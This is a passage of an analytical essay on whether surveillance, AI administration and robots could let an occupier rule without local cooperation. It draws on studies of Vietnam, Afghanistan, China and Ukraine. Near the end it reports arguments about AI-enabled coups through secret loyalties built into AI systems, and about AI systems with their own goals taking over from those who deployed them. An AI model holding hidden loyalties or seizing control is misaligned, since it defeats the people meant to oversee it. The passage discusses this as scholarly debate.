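The Hamlet Evaluation System, which supplied the grades in the studies of bombing in Vietnam, began in 1967. American advisers graded every hamlet in their districts each month, and a computer turned the grades into maps and percentages. An adviser might cover dozens of hamlets. Few advisers spoke Vietnamese, so they relied on interpreters and on district chiefs who wanted to report progress. The advisers' own superiors also wanted progress, and some advisers later described pressure to raise their grades. At the end of 1967 the system placed about two-thirds of the population in relatively secure areas. The communists' Tet Offensive began a few weeks later, and the figure fell to about 60 percent.

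In 1970 the Americans switched to grades that a computer calculated from advisers' answers to factual questions, using weights the advisers did not know. This made it harder for advisers to aim for a particular grade, though they could still slant an answer or give a false one they believed.

The US Army tried to acquire local knowledge more directly with the Human Terrain System, which ran from 2007 to 2014 and cost more than $700 million. It attached small teams that included social scientists to brigades in Iraq and Afghanistan to advise commanders on tribes, disputes and customs. The commander who received the first team, in eastern Afghanistan, credited it with a 60 percent fall in combat operations, but nobody published evidence to confirm this. Many team members did not speak the local language, and most left within a year or so. The American Anthropological Association's board opposed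 the programme because people could hardly give free consent to an interviewer who arrived with soldiers, and because commanders might use the answers to choose targets. Three of the programme's social scientists died from attacks in the field.

Biometric registers were more useful for the narrower task of identifying individuals. American forces recorded fingerprints, irises and faces at checkpoints, in prisons and on village patrols. The New York Times reported in 2011 that they had records on about 2.2 million Iraqis and 1.1 million Afghans. Analysts could match a fingerprint on a bomb fragment to a name without an informant. After about 475 inmates tunnelled out of a Kandahar prison that year, checkpoints and border posts caught about 35 of them within days. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government, found in 2012 that biometrics had identified about 3,000 known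 enemy fighters in Afghanistan since 2004, or about one for every 370 people on record.

The registers became a danger to people who had cooperated. When the Afghan government fell in 2021, the Taliban captured some of the handheld scanners. MIT Technology Review described the Afghan security forces' payroll database as a greater risk. The database held about half a million records, which included the names of each recruit's relatives and of the elders who had vouched for him or her. A year later, German researchers bought a used American scanner on eBay for $68 and found data on 2,632 people on it. People whom an occupier asks to register therefore have to consider who will hold the register after the occupier leaves.

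### Phones, cameras and face recognition

At the start of 2004, fewer than one in ten Iraqis lived within range of a mobile phone signal. *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (Shapiro and Weidmann 2015) used the growth of the network to test whether phones helped the insurgents, who could coordinate attacks and set off bombs with them, or the soldiers, who could trace calls and receive tips. The study drew on the locations and opening dates of about 2,400 towers and records of 168,730 attacks. The month a tower opened depended largely on land titles, permits and lease disputes, so the timing was close to random.

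Attacks fell by about 40 percent of their average level around towers that brought a signal to new places, but did not fall around towers that only added capacity. The effect was smaller across whole districts, where a typical increase of 1.8 towers meant 1.1 fewer attacks the next month, a fall of 10 percent. This effect faded after about two months.

Shapiro and Weidmann think tips did more than phone tracing to reduce violence. Tracing mainly helps soldiers catch commanders who operate over a wide area, so it would not explain a fall in violence close to each new tower. The effect was also strongest in Sunni areas, where insurgents were best able to punish informers. A direct test would need classified records. If they are right, phones reduced violence by making it safer for people to report insurgents they already wanted to report.

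Better communications do not always favour the government. Shapiro and Weidmann cite a study of Africa in which new phone coverage was associated with slightly more conflict, perhaps because governments there could do less with tips, or because phones made violence more likely to be reported. Insurgents also seem to have disagreed about which side phones helped. Iraqi insurgents spared the phone network and threatened companies that were slow to maintain it, but insurgents in Afghanistan and India attacked phone networks, as Shapiro and Siegel describe in *Coordination and security*.

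China's digital surveillance has allowed researchers to study what a government does with information that people have not volunteered. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) considers a dictator who cannot tell radical opponents from moderate ones, and who buys off the moderates with public services that go to everybody. If surveillance identifies the radicals, arresting them is cheaper than providing those services. Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police system of population databases and internet monitoring that later added street cameras. Some areas got the system years before others, so he could compare changes in areas that had it with changes in areas that did not.

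Security spending rose by 3.6 to 11.6 percent more in the areas that completed the first phase early. After the cameras arrived, pilot counties held about 0.1 more political prisoners per year than other counties, nearly doubling the average of 0.13. Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly where the police had the new system. The gap in prisoners had closed by 2017, perhaps because the police had already arrested most dissidents or because dissidents had learned to hide. Better information thus led local governments to spend more on coercion and gave them less reason to treat the population well.

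In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether face recognition reduces unrest. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, and thousands of police contracts with AI companies. Police buy more of this technology after unrest, so a simple comparison would make it look useless or harmful. The researchers instead predicted unrest from local weather, which affects whether people gather, and from whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. They then checked whether weather favourable to gathering increased unrest less where the police already had more AI.

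An increase of one standard deviation in police AI reduced the effect of favourable weather by about a quarter, and a similar increase in both AI and cameras reduced it by at least half. Cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks made no difference either, so the result does not simply reflect well-run cities that readily adopt new technology. Police also hired fewer officers after buying AI, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. The evidence is still fairly weak, because the basic estimate has a wide margin of error and the police chose where to buy the systems.

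*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a 2026 conference paper, offers an explanation for why studies of surveillance and protest disagree. Visible cameras work by making people restrain themselves, whereas algorithms that identify people let the police step in. Evidence suggests that self-restraint may not last. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that monitoring in China increases everyday compliance, but the effect weakens as people get used to it and reconsider the risk of breaking a rule.

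Gohdes's *Repression in the digital age* used machine learning to sort more than 60,000 records of people killed by the Syrian regime into targeted and untargeted killings. In early results (Gohdes 2014), one in four killings was targeted in provinces with full internet access, compared with fewer than one in ten in provinces with none. Internet access may have helped the regime find particular people. But the regime controlled the network, and shutdowns coincided with heavier violence, especially where rebels were challenging its forces. Much of the difference could therefore reflect where the army was fighting, as Kalyvas's theory of control would also predict.

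### False flags when insurgents are rare

Suppose that 1,000 insurgents live among 1,000,000 people. A system catches 95 percent of the insurgents and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It flags 950 insurgents and 9,990 innocent people (1 percent of 999,000), so only 8.7 percent of the people on its list are insurgents. In general, if a share *b* of the population are insurgents, the system catches a share *s* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, then the insurgents' share of the list is

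*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Catching every insurgent would raise the share only to 9.1 percent. Lowering the rate of false flags would raise it far more, as the table shows for a system that still catches 95 percent of insurgents.

| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Number | Insurgents' share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 90% |
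| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99% |

If selective punishment means that nine out of ten people punished are guilty, the system must make about a hundred times fewer false flags.

The crude system could still deter people. In the deterrence model, deterrence depends on the gap between a resister's risk of punishment (95 percent here) and a bystander's (1 percent), which is very wide. But if the police can arrest only 2,000 of the 10,940 people on the list and have to choose at random, a resister's risk falls from 95 percent to 17 percent. With one false flag per 10,000 people, the list would have about 1,050 names and the police could arrest them all. Under the crude system, residents who see that most of those arrested had done nothing may also conclude that staying quiet is no protection, even though their own risk is small.

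In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) use a similar calculation to argue that population-wide prediction will always fail. A ruler who lowers the threshold for suspicion punishes too many innocent people, and one who raises it misses real opponents. They write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic. Their conclusion is too strong, because the arithmetic shows only how accurate a system has to be, and more evidence can make it more accurate. If everyone on the first list is checked with a second test of the same quality, about 903 insurgents and 100 innocent people remain, so 90 percent of those still listed are guilty.

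The second test helps this much only if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. An innocent man whose brother is an insurgent may live at a suspicious address, call suspicious numbers and travel to a suspicious village, so several tests may wrongly flag him for the same reason. Informants can improve the odds more simply. If a tip directs the system to a village where 100 of the 2,000 inhabitants are insurgents, the original crude test flags 95 of them and 19 innocent people, so 83 percent of those it flags are insurgents.

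A ruler also struggles to measure its system's accuracy, because it has no complete list of insurgents to check against and frightened detainees may confess falsely. Human review is supposed to catch errors, but *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), which compares six surveillance and policing systems, finds that users who ignore the rules can make this oversight worthless. One of the six is Lavender, an Israeli army system. In 2024, +972 Magazine reported that Lavender listed suspected militants in Gaza and that officers often spent about 20 seconds checking a name before approving a strike. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts verified its targets.

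Reviewers also fail when they have plenty of time. FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests that followed a false match in the United States up to March 2026. Police held one woman, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

Anastasopoulos and Lian are more convincing when they distinguish confirming someone's identity from finding unknown opponents. The American registers in Afghanistan were good at confirming identity. Police in Xinjiang used their platform to try to find unknown opponents, and officials detained people they could not clear.

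### What current AI adds

Earlier occupiers collected much more information than they could process. Soldiers in Iraq depended on interpreters whose work they could not check, and an intelligence service that recorded millions of calls could listen to only a few. Language models can now translate and summarise calls and messages as they arrive, but the models are less reliable in dialects with little written text.

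China already screens some private messages automatically. In September 2025 a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law 2026) describes a user of the messaging app WeChat who joked to a colleague about immortality. The message vanished from the user's phone, and the colleague never received it.

AI also makes it easier to combine records from different offices. Weber (2025) reports in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* that China has about 700 million cameras and that police can use language models to search hundreds of thousands of them for, say, a person in a green hoodie. Two regional systems that share data across provinces cover 283 million people, a fifth of the population. Weber argues that China's leaders want such systems partly to see events for themselves rather than rely on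 officials who play down riots and exaggerate successes.

This would address the distortion that troubled the Hamlet Evaluation System, because a central office that can read the original messages and watch the video depends less on a district adviser's grade. But local officials can still tamper with the data. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned some bank depositors' pandemic health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite the case and expect officials to inflate threats when their superiors demand vigilance and to hide them when their superiors demand calm. Jennifer Pan, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, says in an interview with Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* that AI also produces large amounts of new text, so a government may have more to sort through than before.

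### What frightened people do not write

People who expect punishment for their opinions hide them, so no system can find those opinions in their messages. The political scientist Eddie Yang argues that repression leaves less useful information in the data from which AI learns, which makes the AI perform worse. He calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in an abstract quoted in *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). He tested the argument with Chinese censorship data and found that accuracy fell as earlier censorship and repression increased. Yang repeated the argument in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* at a conference in 2025.

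Outside data may be a remedy. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) reports that giving Yang's model more censored data hardly helped, but its accuracy improved significantly when it learned from Chinese-language posts on Twitter. Law is more doubtful, because people inside China use puns and codes that seldom appear on foreign sites, and he cites research in which outside data did not make up for the bias. He concludes that censors still need human staff for ambiguous cases.

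An optimist about surveillance can reply that a foreign occupier starts with better data than a long-established dictator. The people it conquers may have written freely until the week of the invasion, and their old messages name their friends and describe their politics. Russian soldiers search phones in occupied Ukraine for this reason. Current language models are also trained on text from all over the world and can often work out a new pun from its context, so they depend less on examples that a censor has labelled. These are strong replies to the claim that AI will fail to recognise expressed dissent. They are weaker replies to the problem of detecting dissent in people who say nothing, and old messages become less useful as opinions change.

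A system that measures public loyalty may also show calm shortly before a revolt, because frightened people praise a government they oppose. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. In Iran the government installed cameras to catch women who broke the Islamic dress code, but the cameras did not prevent a revolt in January 2026, when millions of people took to the streets. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived through extreme violence, with a death toll that may exceed 30,000.

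Some crowds form without a plan that surveillance could discover. In 2024 tens of thousands of students in Henan, many carrying Chinese flags, began cycling 65 kilometres through the night to the city of Kaifeng as a campus craze. Weber points out that the authorities had watched the craze for weeks with drones and cameras and were still shocked by its size.

### Information and the willingness to help

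The optimists' main reply is that a ruler with good information needs very little goodwill. In *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, Dragu and Lupu (2023) analyse a mathematical model in which technology helps opponents organise but can help the government more, by letting it stop them in advance. Opponents need time to find one another and organise, and a government that detects them early can arrest a few people before a crowd forms. Xu's findings on political prisoners fit this account.

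Digital surveillance may also cause less resentment than informers do. Xu (2020), in *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance*, surveyed more than 500 students at two Chinese universities and found that digital surveillance did less harm than in-person surveillance to trust between people and to the regime's legitimacy. But this advantage may depend on how much people know about the surveillance. *Knowing Is Disturbing*, which combines a survey experiment with 50 interviews in China, found that revealing information about digital control significantly reduced support for it. Surveillance deters only people who know about it, so a ruler who hides it to preserve support loses the deterrence. Neither study covered people living under a foreign army.

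Early detection and unobtrusive cameras help a ruler prevent revolt, but they help less when the ruler needs people to use their own judgement on its behalf. Scott describes the work-to-rule strike, in which employees do exactly what the regulations require and production slows or stops because it depended on shortcuts and favours outside the regulations. Similarly, an occupier could watch every official in a ministry and find nobody disobeying, even though the ministry achieved very little. AI could expose some of this by measuring results as well as attendance, but a poor harvest or a broken pump can have many causes besides an unwilling official.

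The Afghan payroll database illustrates this limit. The Americans paid for it largely to find "ghost soldiers", men who existed only on paper so that their commanders could collect the salaries. It linked each payment to a recruit's fingerprints, face and irises. This could help establish that a soldier was real, but it didn't give him a reason to fight in August 2021.

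## Whether AI administration and robots could replace intermediaries and garrisons

If machines could do the work of soldiers, police and clerks, an occupier would depend much less on local people's willingness to help. Unlike Afghan soldiers in 2021, robot guards would not need a reason to keep fighting. But machines do some of the jobs involved in ruling far better than others.

| Task | What machines do in late 2026 | What people still do |
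|---|---|---|
| Guarding | Cameras and remotely operated guns are in routine use; one armed robot held a front-line position for weeks | Decide when to fire; reload and repair |
| Patrol | Camera drones are in routine use; a few police robots direct traffic | Deal with the people they meet |
| Searching | Drones and cameras search open ground | Search homes |
| Arrest | Soldiers have surrendered to machines in isolated cases | Nearly all arrests |
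| Judging | Software drafts documents and finds earlier cases | Decide cases and question witnesses |
| Taxing | Software matches records and flags suspicious ones | Investigate cash businesses and hear appeals |
| Running services | Software answers questions and processes forms | Teach, nurse and mend pumps |
| Bargaining | Software translates and drafts terms | Make promises and keep them |

### Guarding, patrol, searches and arrests

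The war in Ukraine is the largest test of ground robots so far. Farrell (2026) reports in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* that Ukrainian units completed 31,398 missions with them in October, up from 7,511 in January. The vast majority were simple supply runs. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion of ground robots, combat makes up only 2 percent of the robots' tasks, according to *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026). A large Ukrainian manufacturer told Janes in July that "a very small number" of its robots had combat roles, though the number was growing.

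Robots are better at guarding than at most other kinds of enforcement. Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* describes a robot with a machine gun that reportedly held a front-line position for 45 days in late 2025, with soldiers servicing and reloading it every 48 hours. Small Wars Journal reports that such machines cost $10,000 to $30,000. Its operators could decide fairly easily whom to shoot, because almost anyone who approached was an enemy soldier. A guard outside a government office in an occupied city has to let hundreds of people pass and stop the one with a bomb. Israel installed remotely operated turrets at two places in the West Bank in 2022, but they fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets, and a soldier decides when to fire.

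Police robots have done much less. Popa (2026), in *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*, reports that the Chinese city of Hangzhou put 15 humanoid robots on traffic duty in May. They can spot a rider without a helmet and issue a polite warning, but they have no guns and cannot make arrests (AsiaOne, *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers*, 2026). Some American police departments send camera drones to emergency calls, where they often arrive first, but officers still have to follow.

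Searching a building is harder for a machine than watching a street, and Ukrainian commanders still need soldiers to clear and hold ground in towns. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that most ground robots run on wheels or tracks, which are cheap and easy to repair but keep them from climbing, jumping or wading as infantry can. In Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*, Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine, recalls spending nearly forty minutes driving a bomb-disposal robot down a shallow ravine in Afghanistan in 2013. His team often lost radio contact with the robot around buildings and ditches, and the team leader then had to disarm the bomb by hand. Newer robots are better, but an occupier's police would face the same obstacles every day.

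In April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky reported that drones and ground robots had captured a position and taken prisoners without infantry for the first time, according to The Insider's *Robots in arms*. This is the nearest thing to a robotic arrest, but a soldier who surrenders has decided to cooperate with his captors. Police often have to arrest people who run, hide or hold on to a relative.

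### Courts, taxes and services

AI may be able to replace clerks sooner than police officers, because clerks do much of their work on computers. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) defines *AI agents* as systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts, and notes that companies are working to build them. Current language models can already read an application in one language, check it against a database and draft a reply in another. An occupier with such software would need far fewer interpreters and junior officials than the Americans did in Iraq.

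Governments automated decisions before AI agents existed, with some discouraging results. Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian programme called Robodebt compared welfare payments with people's average income and automatically demanded money back. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. Robodebt used a crude formula rather than AI, but officials had removed the human check that might have caught the errors, and people struggled to find anyone who could correct them. Amsterdam was more careful with Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. The city dropped it after a 2023 pilot found that it still treated some groups unfairly.

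Smart Check is one of the six systems that Sania and colleagues compare. They find that governments also use administrative data for policing and political punishment. An occupier would be tempted to do the same, but if people expect a clinic or tax office to pass their details to the police, some will stay away, and the occupier will know less about them than before.

Courts have adopted AI more cautiously than welfare offices have. Chinese courts use it to search cases and draft documents, but in 2022 the country's highest court said that AI must not decide cases in place of judges. Better models may be able to write a sound judgment, but they would still depend on witnesses willing to talk, and witnesses under an occupation may fear both the occupiers and the people resisting them.

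In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI assistant called Diella "minister" for public procurement. Diella had previously helped citizens obtain documents online. Rama kept legal responsibility for it, so the appointment is closer to an experiment than to government by AI.

Bargaining with local leaders may be the hardest task to automate. A leader who brings his followers over to an occupier wants money, office or protection in return, and he has to believe that the occupier will still provide them in five years. Software can estimate what each faction wants and draft terms at any hour, but better drafting will not persuade him that the occupier will keep to those terms.

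### Enforcers for the whole world

Quinlivan's ratio of 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants gives a rough idea of how much labour machines would have to replace. At that ratio, a world of about 8.2 billion people would require 164 million soldiers and police, roughly eight times the number of active soldiers worldwide. The ratio is only a rule of thumb, and other ratios give very different totals.

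| Standard | Per 1,000 inhabitants | World total |
|---|---|---|
| Quinlivan's ratio | 20 | 164 million |
| McGrath's minimum | 13 | 107 million |
| American troops in Japan after 1945 | 5 | 41 million |
| Britons in the army and police in India, 1931 | 0.17 | 1.4 million |

The lower totals leave out the Japanese and Indian police and officials who did most of the governing. An outside power that wanted to govern without local staff would need a total closer to the highest in the table.

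Suppose a quarter of the 164 million enforcers are on duty at any moment, filling 41 million posts. If a robot can work for a fraction *u* of the time, the ruler needs 41/*u* million robots. At *u* = 0.9, that is about 46 million robots. At $20,000 each, they would cost $0.9 trillion, about a third of what the world's governments spent on their armed forces in 2024. But today's machines are not that dependable. Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* describes one supply robot that was on the move for 88.5 hours in a month, or about 12 percent of the time. At that rate, the ruler would need some 340 million robots, costing $6.8 trillion, though a robot that only stands guard could work for longer.

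Ukrainian factories delivered 15,000 ground robots to front-line units in 2025, up from 2,000 the year before, and the government planned to contract for 50,000 in 2026. At 50,000 a year, it would take more than nine centuries to build 46 million robots. But the world's car makers build about 90 million vehicles a year, so a large industrial power could eventually make enough robots if it made them a high enough priority.

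Finding people to operate the robots is a bigger obstacle. Bidochko reports that each additional drone generally needs another operator, and quotes one manufacturer's estimate that at most 1 percent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. With one operator for each robot on duty, and the same shifts as before, 41 million posts would need 164 million operators, as many people as the robots replaced. If one operator can supervise *r* robots, the number falls to 164/*r* million. Each operator would have to supervise about 117 robots to bring the total, not counting repair crews, down to 1.4 million, the equivalent of the British presence in India.

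The calculation also assumes that one robot can do everything a police officer does, which no robot can as of late 2026. Still, it suggests that more reliable autonomy would save an occupier far more labour than cheaper robots would.

### Casualties, repairs and sabotage

Remote operation already saves lives. Ukraine's General Staff used a model in 2024 to estimate that systematic use of ground robots could cut losses in the units they support by up to 30 percent. The commander of Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, which relies heavily on these robots, expects them to reduce the need for front-line infantry by up to 30 percent by the end of 2026. He thinks the reduction could later reach 80 percent, but that is a forecast about a technology he favours.

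Robotic garrisons would make it easier for an occupier to stay because fewer of its soldiers would die. If Andrew Mack was right that strong states lose small wars because the public at home tires of them, robots would remove one of the main causes of that fatigue. But they would also distance soldiers from the population. In Iraq, the American division that patrolled mostly on foot received hundreds of tips a week, and a villager is unlikely to confide in an armed robot. Villagers could message the occupier instead, as Iraqis did once they had mobile phones, but only if they already wanted to help.

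Robots also need a lot of maintenance. Each Ukrainian brigade's unmanned battalion has a workshop of 10 to 12 people who modify and repair its machines. Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* reports that units use about 200 different models and modify nearly all of them before use. Some parts come from China, and one manufacturer said military units found it harder to buy a spare battery than a new robot. Ukraine is fighting close to its own factories, but a distant occupier would have to bring spares, repair teams and communications with it, and guard all of them.

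Enemy forces destroy many ground robots. One brigade reported losing two to five a day. Six robots failed to reach a Ukrainian soldier trapped near Russian positions before a seventh brought him out alive. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports Ukraine's claim that such losses have forced Russia to use soldiers and armoured vehicles for supply runs again. The General Staff's separate count is lower than the 4,000 in that title, at 3,213 since 2022.

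Robots without soldiers have also done badly against an enemy with its own drones. Ukraine sent 28 armed robots against Russian positions near Lyman, according to Russian sources cited in Defense Express' *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. Russian drones defeated the robots, writes Axe (2026) in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, but he expects the loss to matter little because Ukraine is building tens of thousands of ground robots.

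People under occupation would seldom have an army's drones and jammers, so these loss rates are probably too high for a robot garrison. But they would live among the robots and could cover a camera, dig a ditch across a patrol route or steal a battery. They could also attack many machines at once, as Hamas did at the Gaza barrier. A captured robot might give them a weapon or the occupier's data. Many language models can run on an ordinary computer, and users don't need the maker's permission, so resisters could use one to invent thousands of plausible tips and make the true ones harder to find.

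### Why it matters that soldiers can refuse

Soldiers and officials can refuse orders. In August 1991, a coup by hardliners in Moscow against the Soviet president collapsed partly because an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament. Several writers on AI fear that automation would remove this check on rulers.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve their people reasonably well largely because they depend on them for taxes, labour and soldiers. Security forces restrain a government because they might overthrow it, or let others do so, if it treats them or the part of the population they come from too badly. Units and individuals can also refuse particular orders. AI would weaken both restraints, and better surveillance might let the government stop protests before they started. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to oil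 states whose rulers need little tax from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

In their account, nobody has to plan this. Governments adopt AI because it is cheaper, because rival states are adopting it, and because software does not take bribes or build up a following of its own. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry about a deliberate version. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), they argue that a small group could seize power by making AI systems openly loyal to one leader, by building secret loyalties into systems that others trust, or by keeping the most capable systems to itself.

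In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance and any number of AI systems that reliably share its goals. They point out that many rebellions succeed because the regime's own supporters join in or stand aside, which such AI systems would not do. The population could no longer harm the institution "by inaction", so Sharp's method of withdrawing cooperation would not work.

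They also consider giving every person an AI watcher as capable as a human. In 2022, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watchers for 8.2 billion people would cost about $720 trillion a year, around six times the world's economic output. The price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Another decade at those rates would cut the annual cost to between $2.4 trillion and $120 trillion. The lower figure is close to current world military spending.

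Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a ruler would need so much surveillance. They think it might only have to keep others from acquiring powerful weapons and from leaving for parts of space beyond its control. That is a much narrower aim than governing, because a ruler could achieve it and still be unable to get a village to pay its taxes or send its children to school.

### What carries over to foreign rule

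These arguments mostly concern a state and its own people, where soldiers may have relatives in the crowd. Foreign soldiers, like the replacement guards at Vorkuta, are less likely to refuse orders, and empires often policed one conquered people with troops from another. People under foreign rule therefore have less protection to lose if robots replace soldiers.

Automating the intermediaries could matter more. Uyghur police, Chechen militiamen and French officials provided knowledge and labour that the outside power lacked, and most of them could work slowly or ask for something in return. An occupier would have no reason to bargain with machines that did the same work. The Afghan army and the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell quickly because each officer or official expected the others to give up. A garrison of robots would not collapse that way, but it could still stop working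 after its patron left. The Afghan air force depended on foreign contractors for maintenance, and robots would depend on them even more.

Automation would also change why anyone would want to rule another country. Let *W* be what the population's labour is worth to the ruler, *R* the value of the land and its resources, *S* the value of preventing attacks from the territory, and *C* the cost of ruling. Ruling pays if

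*W* + *R* + *S* > *C*

Suppose that *W* is 60, *R* and *S* are 10 each and *C* is 40. The ruler gains 40, and a general strike that halves *W* reduces that gain by 30. If machines at home can then do the workers' jobs more cheaply, *W* falls to 0 and a strike no longer affects the ruler's gain. But ruling now yields a net gain only if robots also cut *C* below 20, the sum of *R* and *S*. A power that conquers for tribute, as Germany did when it exploited France, would lose interest. One that wants minerals or fears an attack might stay.

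Kulveit and colleagues warn that once a state no longer depends on its population, even people's basic needs may go unmet. Lipsitz and Kritzer recognised that a foreign ruler that wanted only the land could expel or kill the inhabitants. Before automation was complete, however, strikes might become more effective in a few places. If a few thousand technicians maintained the machines on which most work depended, they could do more damage by stopping work than a million farm labourers could.

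### Obedient machines, home opinion and consent

All of this assumes that the machines obey. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* objects that someone who seizes power with AI has to trust the AI and cannot easily use people to control it. If the systems had goals of their own, they could take over from the person who had armed them. Even obedient systems could fail together. Soldiers usually refuse orders one unit at a time, but a flaw in one widely copied model would exist in every robot that used it, and a hacker who found the flaw might disable them all.

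Finnveden and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably share a ruler's goals, but they expect that enough time and effort would solve the problem. They suggest testing systems in simulated crises, resetting them often, and having several different systems vote on important decisions. These precautions would help with random faults but offer less assurance against deliberate attacks. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure about cyberattacks than about any other threat to a dominant power's defences.

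O'Keefe and colleagues propose designing AI agents to obey the law, which would restore a form of refusal. A police robot built this way should refuse to fire on a peaceful crowd if the law forbids it. This could protect citizens whose constitution still works. Under an occupation, however, the ruler writes many of the local laws. The protection would then depend on whether the machines also followed the international law of occupation, which bans collective punishment, and on who could change their instructions.

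People at home might still object. The French public turned against the war in Algeria partly because of torture, and using robots would not make torture or massacre more acceptable. Engineers and suppliers can also refuse to help. Microsoft cut off some of its services to Israel's Unit 8200, although the unit had already moved its recordings elsewhere. A government that had automated its own police could ignore much of this opposition. If it no longer needed its citizens' consent, it would have fewer reasons to end an occupation they disliked.

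Rule without any consent could also collapse suddenly. Russian soldiers suppressed protests in Kherson in the spring of 2022, but crowds welcomed the Ukrainian army when the Russians withdrew that November. A robotic garrison might hold such a city for much longer, perhaps for as long as it had power, working software and spare parts. But if the machines stopped working, few residents would have a reason to defend a ruler that had used them to replace local police and officials.

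## What arguments about a decisive strategic advantage from AI assume

Some writers on AI expect that the first state or company to get far enough ahead will be able to decide what happens everywhere. They describe in detail how it would defeat rival armed forces, but say much less about how it would rule. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A large enough lead in AI gives its owner military dominance.
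2. Military dominance lets the leader disarm or deter everyone else.
3. A power that can disarm or deter everyone else can decide the world's future.
4. A large enough lead in AI therefore lets its owner decide the world's future.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this outlook the "dominance doctrine". In its summary, AI that automates AI research makes the leader impossible to catch, and the leader uses this advantage to build overwhelming weapons and neutralise its opponents. It could then maintain an unassailable world order. None of these steps explains how the leader would get a population to obey.

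### What each version requires

Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He connects it with a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. In an earlier essay, which Amadori and colleagues quote, he wrote that a singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy while "exerting effective control over major features of its domain". How much control this requires depends on which features count as major. A singleton that controlled only weapons and AI research could leave taxes, schools and courts to existing governments.

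In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, makes a bolder military claim about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. He writes that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". His political aims for the United States are more modest. Once it was clearly going to win, the United States would offer to stay out of the affairs of China and other rivals and share the peaceful benefits if they accepted safety rules and limits on dangerous technology. He fears that a dictator with the same lead would impose his will abroad and use millions of robots to police his own people.

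In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries but would still have to fear nuclear retaliation. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer have to fear retaliation and could decide what happened to its rivals. They suggest that if only one country had superintelligence, its rivals might be as helpless as the Aztecs were against the Spaniards. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because native allies made up about 98 percent of the army that attacked the Aztec capital.

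Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* gives the narrowest definition. A leader has a decisive strategic advantage if it has the ability, and plausibly the political will, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues to advance. Because the definition includes political will, a weapon that gives one actor a decisive advantage may be useless to another. Pimpale also counts an enforceable treaty that puts advanced AI under a joint international project, since the countries leading the project would then have the advantage together.

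At the other extreme, Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, define a decisive strategic advantage as a position that secures the leader's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and lasts indefinitely. They doubt that anyone could achieve this.

The table compares these versions with the five aims a victor may have: destroying forces, denying an activity, extracting wealth, securing obedience, and governing so that order lasts.

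| Version | What the leader must do | Aims it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Subnuclear dominance | Subdue rivals that keep their nuclear deterrent | Destroying forces; denying some activities |
| Pimpale's definition | Stop rivals from developing stronger technology | Denying an activity |
| Aschenbrenner's deal | Get rivals to accept limits in return for noninterference | Denying an activity |
| Strategic monopoly | Remove nuclear deterrents and decide rivals' fate | Destroying forces; obedience, at least from governments |
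| Bostrom's singleton | Prevent all threats to its supremacy and control major features of the world | Permanent denial; obedience on whatever counts as major |
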